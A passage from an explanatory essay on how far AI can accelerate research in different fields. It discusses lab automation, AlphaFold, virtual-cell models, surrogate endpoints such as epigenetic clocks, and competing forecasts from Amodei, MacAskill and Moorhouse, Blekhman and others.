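| Growing altered cells | 1 week | 30 weeks | 10 weeks | 3 |
| Breeding one generation of mice | 11 weeks | 130 weeks | 110 weeks | 1.2 |

The factor of 29 is a high estimate. A chemist who gets results every day can often choose the next experiment within a day, in which case ten rounds would take 15 days and the factor would be only 3. However, a robot can also start the next round overnight, while the chemist sleeps.

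Chemistry, materials science and work with microbes or cell extracts have the most to gain from automation because their experiments are short, their samples fit in small containers, and an instrument can often read the result without human help. Protein design is particularly well suited to automation because a laboratory can test thousands of designs in parallel. MegaRobo has promised to test more than 10,000 designs for a competition open to any AI model. Research on materials that have to last for decades gains less, since robots can make a new alloy quickly but can't shorten a long creep test.

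In some fields, more funding increases experimental capacity only slowly. A particle accelerator like the Large Hadron Collider takes years to build. Drug trials need volunteers, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI could make them harder to find. If AI designs treatments for ever smaller groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from.

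## When can a simulation or an early marker replace a slow experiment?

Robots can't make mice mature faster, so researchers can avoid the wait only by replacing the slow experiment. They can predict its result with a computer model, or measure an early marker instead of an outcome that takes years. Where a replacement works, part of an experimental field becomes in-silico, and AI can speed up that part much more.

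To replace a slow experiment, a model needs known physical laws to calculate from or ample data from similar experiments to learn from. Its predictions must also capture what researchers care about. People have to keep checking it against new experiments, because a model that fits old data can fail on new cases. Weather models meet all these conditions, but most models of living things meet only some.

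### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom in the folded protein from the order of its amino acids. Kohli (2026), who leads the company's science programme, writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that working out a single structure in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

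AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, first collects the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as proteins evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network combines these clues with patterns from known structures to predict the coordinates of the atoms, and estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

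Protein folding suited AI unusually well. A network could learn from about 170,000 structures that biologists had solved by experiment and deposited in a public archive since 1971. Success was also easy to measure, by how close each predicted atom was to its real position. And from 1994 a regular contest, CASP, tested predictions against structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. The first AlphaFold won the contest in 2018, but Kohli says it wasn't accurate enough to be useful to scientists. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 came close to the accuracy of experiments.

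The AlphaFold database now covers more than 200 million proteins, most of which nobody would have studied in a laboratory. A biologist who only wants to see where a mutation lies in a protein can often use the predicted structure instead of doing an experiment. Predictions also save time for researchers who still do the experiment. X-ray measurements of a crystal lack some of the information needed to reconstruct the protein. Researchers often had to prepare extra crystals to get that information, but a good prediction can often provide it.

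Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, analysed 5 million publications, patents and protein structures to study how AlphaFold 2 had affected research. Scientists who built on it submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures than other structural biologists and studied more unusual proteins, though they published only 2.5 per cent more papers. AlphaFold 2 therefore seems to have made experiments more productive instead of ending them.

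The evidence on medicine is mixed. Papers that built on AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but researchers who used it saw no such increase. Both the papers and the researchers were 23 to 34 per cent more likely to be cited in a patent. But citations don't show that the research led to a working drug, and most drugs begun since 2021 would still be in development. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also can't rule out that better-funded teams were more likely to adopt AlphaFold 2.

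A protein's structure can show where a drug might attach, but not whether blocking the protein will help a patient. If finding the structure took one year of a 12-year drug project, removing that year would make the project only about 1.1 times as fast. How proteins change shape and what they do are also open problems, according to Kohli.

### From electrons to cells

AlphaFold had to learn from experiments because calculating a protein's shape from the laws of physics takes far too much computation. Physicists know the equations that govern electrons and atoms, but the computation needed to solve them grows extremely fast with the number of particles.

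A computer needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 numbers to describe one electron on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction. Two electrons affect each other, so describing both takes a number for every pair of positions, or a million numbers. The ten electrons of a water molecule would need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, far more than any computer can store. Physicists have much better methods than this grid, but each one that handles more atoms leaves something out. The sizes in the table come from Melissa Du's *The Scientist and the Simulator*, and the computing requirements are rules of thumb.

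| Method | What it tracks | Practical size | Cost of ten times as many atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly exact quantum calculation | How every electron affects the others | Tens of atoms | Millions of times as much, or more |
| Density functional theory | The overall density of electrons | Hundreds of atoms | About 1,000 times as much |
| Classical force field | Atoms as balls joined by springs | Millions of atoms | About 10 times as much |

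The springs in most classical force fields can't break, so these simulations can't show a chemical reaction. Learned models of atomic forces combine much of the accuracy of density functional theory with a cost closer to that of the springs. Researchers first calculate the energy of many small groups of atoms with density functional theory. A neural network then learns to predict each atom's share of the energy from the positions of its neighbours:

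E = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ

force on atom i = −∂E/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the position of atom i, and the second line means that each atom is pushed in the direction that lowers the total energy fastest. The program moves every atom slightly, recalculates the forces and repeats. Because each atom depends only on its neighbours, simulating ten times as many atoms takes about ten times as long. Bonds can also form and break.

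Stanford HAI lists one such model, MACE-MP-0, that covers nearly all materials. It also lists OMol25, a training set of more than 100 million density functional calculations on groups of up to 350 atoms. A network trained on small groups can simulate much larger ones if the atoms' surroundings resemble those in its training data.

A learned model also reproduces the errors in the calculations it was trained on. GNoME, which predicts new crystals, was trained on density functional theory calculations and scanned candidates that Kohli says would have taken centuries to evaluate by traditional means. But those calculations put each element in fixed positions, the simplification that misled the A-Lab, so a faster model of them would repeat the mistake.

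Even the methods that need little computation can't simulate a cell atom by atom. A human cell contains roughly 100 trillion atoms, 100 million times as many as a million-atom simulation. Time is an even bigger obstacle. Atoms vibrate so fast that the program can advance only about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step. At 1,000 steps a second, simulating one two-hour cycle of a mouse's segmentation clock would take about 230 million years.

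Physicists often deal with large numbers of particles by averaging. They can predict how a gas behaves from its temperature and pressure, without tracking every molecule. Du argues that biologists have found no similarly short list of quantities for the cell. A cell has about 10 billion protein molecules with at least 130,000 kinds of interaction between them, and whether it becomes cancerous can depend on which particular molecules meet. Without usable laws, a model of the cell has to be trained on experimental data, as AlphaFold was.

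### Virtual cells against simple baselines

A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a cell responds to a drug or a genetic change. Most of the training data come from experiments in which researchers turn down a different gene in each of many cells, wait a few days, and read the cells' RNA to see which other genes became more or less active. If a model could predict these results, a laboratory could test thousands of changes on a computer and confirm only the best ones in real cells.

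In 2025 the models did badly. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, five of them pretrained on large collections of cell data. One task was to predict what happens when researchers boost two genes at once. The models could learn from the effects of 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and then had to predict 62 other pairs. The simple rival just added up the two separate effects:

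prediction = result for gene A + result for gene B − untreated cells

All seven models had larger errors than this sum. In about 4 per cent of the measurements, altering two genes together had an effect that the sum missed, and no model identified these cases better than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells. For genes whose alteration was not in the training data, none of the models tested consistently predicted the effect better than the average effect of altering the other genes.

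One simple linear model did consistently perform best on the single-gene test. It had learned from the same kind of experiment in another cell line, a population of cells that laboratories keep growing indefinitely. Data from real genetic changes were therefore more useful than huge collections of undisturbed cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but *Systema* tested ten datasets and found that simple averages did about as well as established methods.

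The choice of measure can make the simple methods look better than they are. Predicting the average may give nearly correct values for thousands of genes that hardly change and still miss the few that matter. *VCBench* (2026) found that even simple linear models capture the overall trend but make substantial errors about which genes a change affects. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that the pretrained models do better on some newer measures, and it treats the question as open.

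The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs a yearly contest on this problem. In 2025 almost all entries did worse than a simple baseline on one of the three measures, the average error across all genes, according to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. The 2026 contest was harder because entrants had to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes, one at a time, in cell lines for which they had data only on untreated cells.

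A score of 0 means that a model did no better than the average response to all 300 changes, and 1 means it did as well as repeating the experiment (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*). The median team on the preliminary leaderboard scored 0.071. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won the final with 0.44, less than halfway from the average response to a repeated experiment. It credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge collection of experiments on cells (Illumina, 2026).

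*Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (DeepTech, 2026) examines the leading entries in Arc's virtual cell competition. The top five all started with results from real experiments on other cells and adjusted them to the new cells, which was possible because laboratories had already reduced the activity of 298 of the 300 genes in two common cell lines. The runners-up, two independent researchers, scored 0.33 by combining public data from 128 studies, so a company's private data helped but weren't essential.

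DeepTech also reports the Arc Institute's own analysis of the models' errors. The models mostly missed how cell lines differ in their responses to the same change. In experiments, those responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the top ten models on the preliminary leaderboard predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted too many effects. Turning down one gene typically led to clear changes in 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said that the models so far add little to looking up the result in another cell line.

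Google DeepMind reported better results on 1 December 2026 in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026). The team trained CellGemma, a language model, on 564 million cell profiles and tested it in 32 settings, including some with drugs and cell types it hadn't seen. Repeats of the same experiment never agree perfectly, so the team measured how much of the achievable signal each model recovered. CellGemma recovered 49 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for predicting an average response and 31 per cent for the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage.

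CellGemma closed about a quarter of the gap between the simple average's score and a perfect score. It did so partly by learning only how each response differs from the average, which directed its training towards the differences that other models miss.

The team also used the model to choose experiments. Some cancer treatments use immune cells that attack tumours carrying a particular protein, but many thyroid cancer cells have too little of it. The team used the model to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that might raise the protein's level. They tested some of these in the laboratory and found compounds that raised it and helped the immune cells kill the tumour cells, though the effects varied between cell lines.

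Even a mediocre model can help a laboratory choose which compounds to test, so that it finds more working ones with the same number of tests. The model replaces the search for candidates, but the laboratory still has to verify them by running the tests.

### Snapshots of dead cells

Reading all of a cell's RNA normally destroys the cell, so virtual cell models are trained on snapshots of different cells, never of the same cell before and after a treatment. Critics say such data can't show how a cell gets from one state to another.

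The objection is easiest to see with numbers. Take two cell populations in which half of the cells are active and half inactive at any moment. In the first, each cell switches at a rate of 0.1 per hour in either direction, or about once in ten hours. In the second, the rate is 0.001 per hour, or about once in 1,000 hours. The active share is the same in both:

active share = rate of switching on / (rate of switching on + rate of switching off) = 1/2

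The two populations look the same in a snapshot. But a drug that kills only active cells would wipe out almost all of the first population within three days, while about 47 per cent of the second would survive by staying inactive. A model trained only on such snapshots couldn't predict which would happen.

Taking snapshots every few hours after the drug is given would reveal the difference, which addresses part of the objection. But each snapshot still measures different cells, and each added time point raises the cost. Researchers can film living cells, but they can track only a few proteins at a time. They can also extract a little RNA from a cell without killing it, but not yet from anywhere near the millions of cells these models are trained on.

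RNA may also be the wrong thing to predict. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, from Turbine, a company that simulates cells, calls RNA only a "fingerprint" of the cell's hidden state. Turbine wants to judge models on the result a user needs, such as whether a drug kills a tumour cell. AlphaFold avoided this problem because biologists wanted the protein structure itself.

Virtual cells would be most valuable for studying cells that researchers can't easily experiment on, but predictions about those cells are also the hardest to check. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) points out that many important human cells are rare, don't multiply outside the body, or change once they leave it.

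Even a perfect virtual cell would remove only some of the waiting in biology, because most of the experiments it could replace last days or weeks. A model of how a cell responds within a few days doesn't predict how a mouse ages over three years, and nobody has data on millions of ageing mice to train a model that would.

### When is an early marker good enough?

A surrogate endpoint keeps the experiment but ends it sooner. It is valid if it captures the treatment's effect on the real outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice put a strict version of this condition into a formula:

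P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker)

P stands for probability, and the bar means "given". Once doctors know a patient's marker, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the outcome. The marker must also predict the outcome, but that isn't enough on its own, because a treatment can change the marker without changing the disease, or cause harm in a way that the marker doesn't reflect.

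Heart-rhythm drugs failed this test, and many people died as a result. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress the extra beats, reasonably assuming that this would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption by taking patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly giving them either the drug or a placebo.

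The trial stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early, in 1989. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The drugs did improve the marker by suppressing extra beats, but they also altered the heart's electrical signals in a way that could set off fatal rhythms. Counting extra beats didn't reveal that danger, so a model trained to find drugs that suppress extra beats would have selected both.

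HIV treatment is the best-known example of an early marker successfully replacing a slow experiment. Without treatment, the infection takes about ten years on average to develop into AIDS, but an effective drug lowers the amount of virus in the blood within weeks. Pooled results from many trials showed that patients whose virus levels fell further were less likely to develop AIDS or die, across different drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration came to grant full approval based on 48 weeks of viral suppression.

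HIV causes AIDS, so a drug that removes the virus acts on the cause of the disease. Extra heartbeats, by contrast, were partly just a sign of a damaged heart. Even for HIV, the marker doesn't capture all of a drug's effects, so trials still have to check separately for side effects.

### Epigenetic clocks

Research on human ageing would gain more from a good surrogate than almost any other field, because the real outcome takes decades to observe. The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate biological age (how much a body has aged, as distinct from its age in years). They base the estimate on methyl groups, small chemical marks that attach to DNA at particular sites. As people age, the share of cells carrying the mark rises at some sites and falls at others.

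A clock is usually a weighted sum:

estimated age = a₀ + a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + aₙmₙ

Each m is the share of DNA copies with the mark at one site, and a computer chooses the weights a that best fit the training data. Steve Horvath's 2013 clock uses 353 sites, and its estimates were typically within about four years of a person's age in samples from many tissues.

But a clock that always gave a person's exact age would be useless as a marker, because it would read 60 for every 60-year-old, whether they were about to die or would live to 100. Later designers therefore trained their clocks on health and survival, which they could do quickly because long studies had already collected the data. GrimAge, for example, was trained on blood samples and deaths from the Framingham Heart Study.

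These clocks predict who is likely to die sooner, but that doesn't show they capture the effect of a treatment. In the CALERIE trial, healthy adults who weren't obese tried to eat a quarter less for two years and managed about 12 per cent less. Researchers later applied several clocks to stored blood from about 200 participants, including a comparison group that ate as usual.

| Clock | What its designers trained it to predict | Effect of eating less |
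|---|---|---|
| PhenoAge | A score, based on age and blood tests, that predicts death | None detected |
| GrimAge | Time until death, using estimates of blood proteins and smoking | None detected |
| DunedinPACE | How fast 19 measures of health worsened from age 26 to 45 | Ageing 2 to 3 per cent slower |

The clocks gave different results, and the trial can't show which are right. The diet may have slowed ageing in a way that two of the clocks don't measure, or DunedinPACE may have responded to a change that has no effect on lifespan. The participants were 38 years old on average, so it will take decades to learn whether the dieters live longer.

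The researchers noted that in other studies, ageing 2 to 3 per cent more slowly was associated with a 10 to 15 per cent lower risk of death. But those studies compared people who happened to age at different rates and did not assign them to a diet. CAST's designers had the same kind of observational evidence about extra heartbeats.

Measurement error is a smaller problem. Albert Higgins-Chen and colleagues reported in 2022 that some well-known clocks could give ages up to nine years apart when a laboratory measured the same sample twice. They also built versions that largely remove this noise, whereas no similar fix exists for the missing evidence on treatments.

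### Validating a marker can take as long as the wait

To check Prentice's condition, researchers need to know how the treatment affects the real outcome, which only a long study can measure. The process therefore saves no time for the first treatment.

Testing a clock against survival would take a large but not impossible trial. As with the mammography trial, detecting a 12 per cent reduction would take about 1,900 cases, which here means deaths. Roughly 2 per cent of people aged about 70 die each year, so following 19,000 of them for five years would be enough. The trial would show whether a treatment started at 70 helps and whether the clock had predicted this, but not what happens to people who start at 40.

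Validating a marker speeds up the trials of later treatments. Suppose a trial takes ten years with the real outcome and one year with a marker, and each new treatment builds on the result of the last. Five treatments in a row would take 50 years without the marker. If the first ten-year trial validates the marker, the other four take a year each and the total is 14 years, about 3.6 times faster. This works only if the marker stays valid for the later treatments, which is less certain when they act on the body in a new way.

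Sometimes researchers can test an early marker using long studies that already exist. Chronic kidney disease can take many years to destroy the kidneys, so a team led by Lesley Inker asked whether the early decline in kidney function could serve as a surrogate. The team pooled 47 finished trials with about 60,000 patients and compared each treatment's effect on the decline over three years with its effect on kidney failure and other severe loss of function. The effect on the three-year decline predicted the effect on these later outcomes almost perfectly.

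Old data can validate a marker only if researchers assigned the treatments at random, measured the marker after treatment began, and followed the patients until the real outcome. Framingham has the marker and the outcome but no assigned treatments, so it can help to build a clock but not validate it. Finished trials of cholesterol or blood-pressure drugs may be better, because researchers stored blood from some of them and know how the drugs affected survival. A laboratory could run the clocks on those samples within months.

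Researchers can also test markers faster in mice, by checking whether a mouse clock would have distinguished the drugs that extended lifespan in the Interventions Testing Program from those that did not. A marker that passed in mice would still have to be tested in people.

AI can search stored samples for new markers far faster than people can, but a faster search produces more false leads. If AI tests 10,000 worthless markers, about 500 will pass the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance by chance. Researchers need further trials to rule these out, and for most slow diseases only a few suitable trials exist.

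Checking and correcting a stand-in measure is much easier when real results arrive quickly, as they did in the 2026 cell contest. Contestants could submit only two entries a day for official scoring, so the AI agents of Wang, Yuan and colleagues built their own stand-in for the official score. At first its correlation with the official score was only 0.24. The agents rebuilt the stand-in whenever it disagreed with an official result, and the correlation rose to about 0.8. They received 47 official scores in little more than a month, whereas a team validating a marker of human ageing might wait five years for a single result.

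## How far apart do forecasters expect fields to move?

Nearly all forecasters expect AI to speed up mathematics and software more than medicine. They disagree about how much it will speed up the slower fields. Optimists expect biology to progress about ten times as fast, while sceptics think AI will barely shorten today's projects.

None of the forecasters gives a number for the gap between mathematics and biology, but their forecasts for biology imply one. In the second half of 2026, AI sped up progress on well-known mathematical problems roughly 50 times. If mathematics kept up that pace, which is doubtful, and biology became ten times as fast, mathematics would have gained five times as much as biology. If biology hardly changed, mathematics would have gained nearly 50 times as much. Forecasters who expect large gains from AI in biology are therefore also predicting a narrower gap.

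### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the best-known optimistic forecast. It imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei expects biology to make 50 to 100 years' worth of unaided human progress within five to ten years of such an AI's arrival, a speed-up of about ten times.

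He doesn't think intelligence can do everything. The table shows the five limits he lists, with his examples.

| Limit | Example | How it might loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Tests on cells replace some animal experiments |
| Need for data | Particle physicists lack the data to choose between their theories | AI helps to build a bigger accelerator |
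| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Hardly at all for chaotic systems |
| Constraints from people | Laws on clinical trials | Better-organised trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back most at first. Later, AI would get around many of them, mainly by inventing better methods.

Amodei bases his figure of ten times on how often biologists make major discoveries. He estimates that they make about one a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR or a better microscope, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many also came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25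 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, Amodei thinks AI could work on many at once and make them at least ten times as often.

Biology would speed up less if only major discoveries came faster. If they account for half of all progress and come ten times as often, while everything else stays at its old pace, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast. Fifty years of progress would then take about nine years, which is still within Amodei's range, but 100 years of progress would take about 18.

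Hindsight also makes it easy to see that a discovery was possible. Biologists first needed experiments to learn what the CRISPR system does, although they could have done them much sooner. Other tools had shorter delays. Optogenetics, another of Amodei's examples, makes neurons fire in response to light. Researchers described a suitable light-sensitive protein from algae in 2003 and were using it in neurons by 2005, so once they had the protein, better thinking could have saved two years at most.

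McCarty accepts Amodei's forecast as a goal but argues that biologists will need much faster experiments and better data to reach it. Plesa calls for better instruments, which would be the kind of discovery that Amodei hopes AI will make more often.

Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year. Experiments and new equipment take time, and researchers need some minimum number of rounds of experiments to learn things they can't deduce.

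Amodei argues that clinical trials needn't rule out the tenfold forecast. He says they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The formula behind the mammography example supports him, since a trial needs about 1,900 cases to detect a 12 per cent reduction in risk but only about 65 to detect a halving. He thinks a very good drug could get through trials in about a year.

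But a strong effect doesn't make a slow disease appear any sooner. Amodei recognises this problem for anti-ageing drugs. He hopes AI will produce cell models, animal models or simulations that are much better at predicting what happens in people.

### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), who study the long-term future, forecast that AI will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress within ten years of matching human researchers. They expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development.

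They start from a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

S is research effort, A is the level that technology has reached, and α is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 means that doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. The negative exponent means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. By this formula, advancing ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as much research effort, and the effort then has to keep growing, for a total rise of roughly a thousandfold over the decade.

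This version treats research as pure thinking. To allow for experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse split the effort into cognitive work, C, and physical labour and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

If P doesn't grow, the first tenfold gain takes 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase in cognitive work over the decade. They project that AI's research effort will grow at least ten-billion-fold in that time, so even a large error in the allowance would not change their conclusion.

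How the formula combines thinking and experiments matters far more. If it multiplies them, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If it takes a harmonic mean instead, as Benjamin Jones's model does, even unlimited thinking can raise S by a factor of only 3.3 and the pace of technology by a factor of about 2.5. With ten times as many experiments, the limit on the pace of technology rises to a factor of about 14. Under that assumption, a century of progress in a decade is possible only if laboratories expand enormously.

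MacAskill and Moorhouse also test a more pessimistic model, in which progress increasingly has to wait for experiments that must be run one after another. In this model, multiplying research effort by ten million raises growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, a 13-fold increase. But they concede that if ideas also get harder to find, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

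However, they expect the shortage of experiments to ease. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing and designing the most useful experiments. Researchers could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. People could move from desk work to laboratory work until robots took it over. Much of this would raise throughput without shortening the slowest experiments.

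They also argue that enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could bring the average across fields to a century's worth, even if medicine and particle physics made no progress.

The economist Charles Jones gives a strong reason to doubt that it would add up this way. He compares the economy to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. He and his coauthors Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones write in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

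Suppose the fast fields supply a tenth of everything people buy, and AI makes that tenth 1,000 times as productive. An ordinary average puts the economy's output at about 100 times its previous level, but the harmonic mean puts it only 11 per cent higher, because people still need the other nine-tenths. In a milder example, farming became vastly more productive, but people didn't want that much more food, and farming now makes up less than 1 per cent of American output.

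Medicine could become one of the fields that limit overall gains in living standards. If software became nearly free but few new drugs appeared, people would spend a growing share of their income on health care, and their standard of living would depend more on the pace of clinical trials than on that of programming. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a note that a sector can shrink as its productivity rises, which makes a simple average of progress across sectors misleading.

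Weak links give more reason to expect a delay than a permanent limit. As AI and robots take over more tasks, fewer weak links remain, and growth could eventually become very fast. The argument is also about income rather than knowledge, and mathematicians could make a century of progress in a decade without making anyone much richer.

### Grants, staff and papers

The biologist Ran Blekhman thinks the forecasts overlook how biomedical scientists spend their time. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and most applicants have to revise and resubmit for years. Recruiting patients, training scientists and negotiating contracts between universities are also slow. He calculates that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 per cent of a project, AI that does both 100 times as fast will shorten the project by less than 5 per cent.

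The senior researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted put cognitive work at 73 per cent of their projects, far above Blekhman's 5 per cent. A share of 73 per cent allows a speed-up of at most 3.7 times, and a share of 5 per cent allows at most 1.05. The two shares cover different things. Blekhman's is only an illustration and leaves out data analysis and writing, which AI also speeds up, while the researchers' includes ethics approval and publication.

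Grant delays also slow research less than their length suggests. Most laboratories run several projects at once, so a team can work on one while it waits for funding for another.

One of Blekhman's examples is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory, not from AI. But few companies would pay veterinarians to stand by unless they had a steady supply of designs worth testing, so AI may have given Capable the reason to reorganise.

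Blekhman expects large gains eventually. He compares AI with the computers that companies bought in the 1980s, which had little visible effect on productivity until the late 1990s, after companies had changed how they worked. He wants funders to decide on grants within four weeks and journals to publish within two weeks. Institutions could make these changes quickly, but he doubts that better AI will cause them to.

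Blekhman's view and Amodei's conflict less than they seem to. Blekhman is mostly describing how long a single project takes with today's institutions, whereas Amodei is counting discoveries across a whole field some years from now. Biologists could make many more discoveries a year by running more good projects at once, even if each project took almost as long as before.

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the number of papers has grown exponentially for decades, while many measures of scientific progress have stayed flat or fallen. They worry that if a lack of papers isn't what holds science back, using AI to write more of them won't speed it up.

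They think AI could even slow progress, because scientists would have more papers to search through and could predict things without understanding them. For example, ancient astronomers with modern AI might have kept improving their Earth-centred model without ever realising that the planets orbit the Sun.

This criticism fits laboratory science, where many researchers report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, much better than it fits mathematics. AI has answered mathematical questions that had been open for decades, which is progress by almost any measure. The evidence of a long slowdown is also disputed. Many studies infer progress from citations or surveys of scientists, and the number of breakthroughs per paper can fall even if the total number does not.

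### Can better thinking replace experiments?

This disagreement is older than today's AI. In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was criticising people who expected a superhuman AI to cure ageing soon after it arrived. Kelly argued that even such an AI couldn't work out how the body ages just by reading everything ever published and thinking about it. It would need many new experiments, which take time.

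In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the opposite case in *That Alien Message*. In his story, people receive a few images from another world and work out much of its physics by thinking about them for a very long time. He claims that a perfect reasoner would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis after seeing three video frames of a falling apple.

Kelly's argument depends on published data not already containing the answer, which varies from question to question. AlphaFold found a way to predict protein structures from data that biologists had already collected, so a lot of thinking was still left to do. But no existing data show the long-term effects of a new drug, and Amodei himself doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better than today's with the limited data from particle accelerators.

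Yudkowsky's argument depends on people learning much less from each observation than they could. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations for something, and each experiment gives a reliable yes or no. Testing the explanations one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. An experimenter who could always find a test that ruled out half of the remaining explanations would need only ten. Nobody could reliably find the answer with nine, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

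If each experiment took one mouse generation of eleven weeks, 500 in a row would take more than a century and ten would take about two years. Cutting 500 experiments to ten through better thinking would save almost all of the time, as Yudkowsky expects, but the mice would still take two years, as Kelly expects. The perfect experimenter might plan all ten tests in advance and run them together. In practice, biologists can rarely find a test that divides the possibilities so neatly, and unreliable results force them to repeat experiments. But an experiment that measures thousands of genes can reveal much more than a yes or no.

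Results in protein design give some support to Yudkowsky's view. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 per cent of its designs worked, so a laboratory would need to test three to five on average to find one that works. Before deep learning, designers often had to test thousands for each target.

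However, those few new experiments built on a huge number of old ones. Horsman (2026) explains in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude got its results by running specialist models that protein designers already use. Such models learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Claude also had a long prompt full of expert advice on running a design project. Horsman estimates that testing the designs probably cost more than $100,000.

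OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a standard method of cloning, which biologists use to copy pieces of DNA inside bacteria. The model introduced a new mechanism and made the method 79 times as efficient. But it needed several rounds of real experiments, and nobody has shown how many a skilled biologist would have needed.

Kelly also assumes that the remaining experiments can't go much faster. That is true of a mouse pregnancy, but less true of research as a whole, because researchers can sometimes find a quicker experiment that answers the same question. Engineers do this when they heat metal to make it wear out sooner. Amodei is counting on biologists to find more of these substitutes, and they have had mixed success so far with embryo models and markers of ageing.

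How much AI speeds up a field may also depend on whether today's kind of AI is good at the kind of thinking the field needs. In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026), who writes on the forum LessWrong, asks what would happen to biology if AI stopped gaining fundamentally new abilities. This "current-shape AI" could still become faster, more reliable and more knowledgeable, but its design would not change much. TsviBT expects it to speed up some tasks by 10 or 100 times, or more, and others only a bit, such as designing novel experiments and understanding concepts.

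If TsviBT is right, the current kind of AI won't fulfill Amodei's forecast, because major discoveries depend heavily on both of those abilities. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that TsviBT may be too pessimistic about concepts, since some of the proofs needed new ideas. But a mathematical AI can learn from thousands of failed attempts a day. Biology has only a few promising cases, such as Co-Scientist's explanation of how bacteria spread drug resistance.

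### Have past forecasts been too slow or too fast?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd writes that anyone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

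| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test (Todd) | 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a major open mathematical problem (median of AI researchers) | About 2054 | 2026 |
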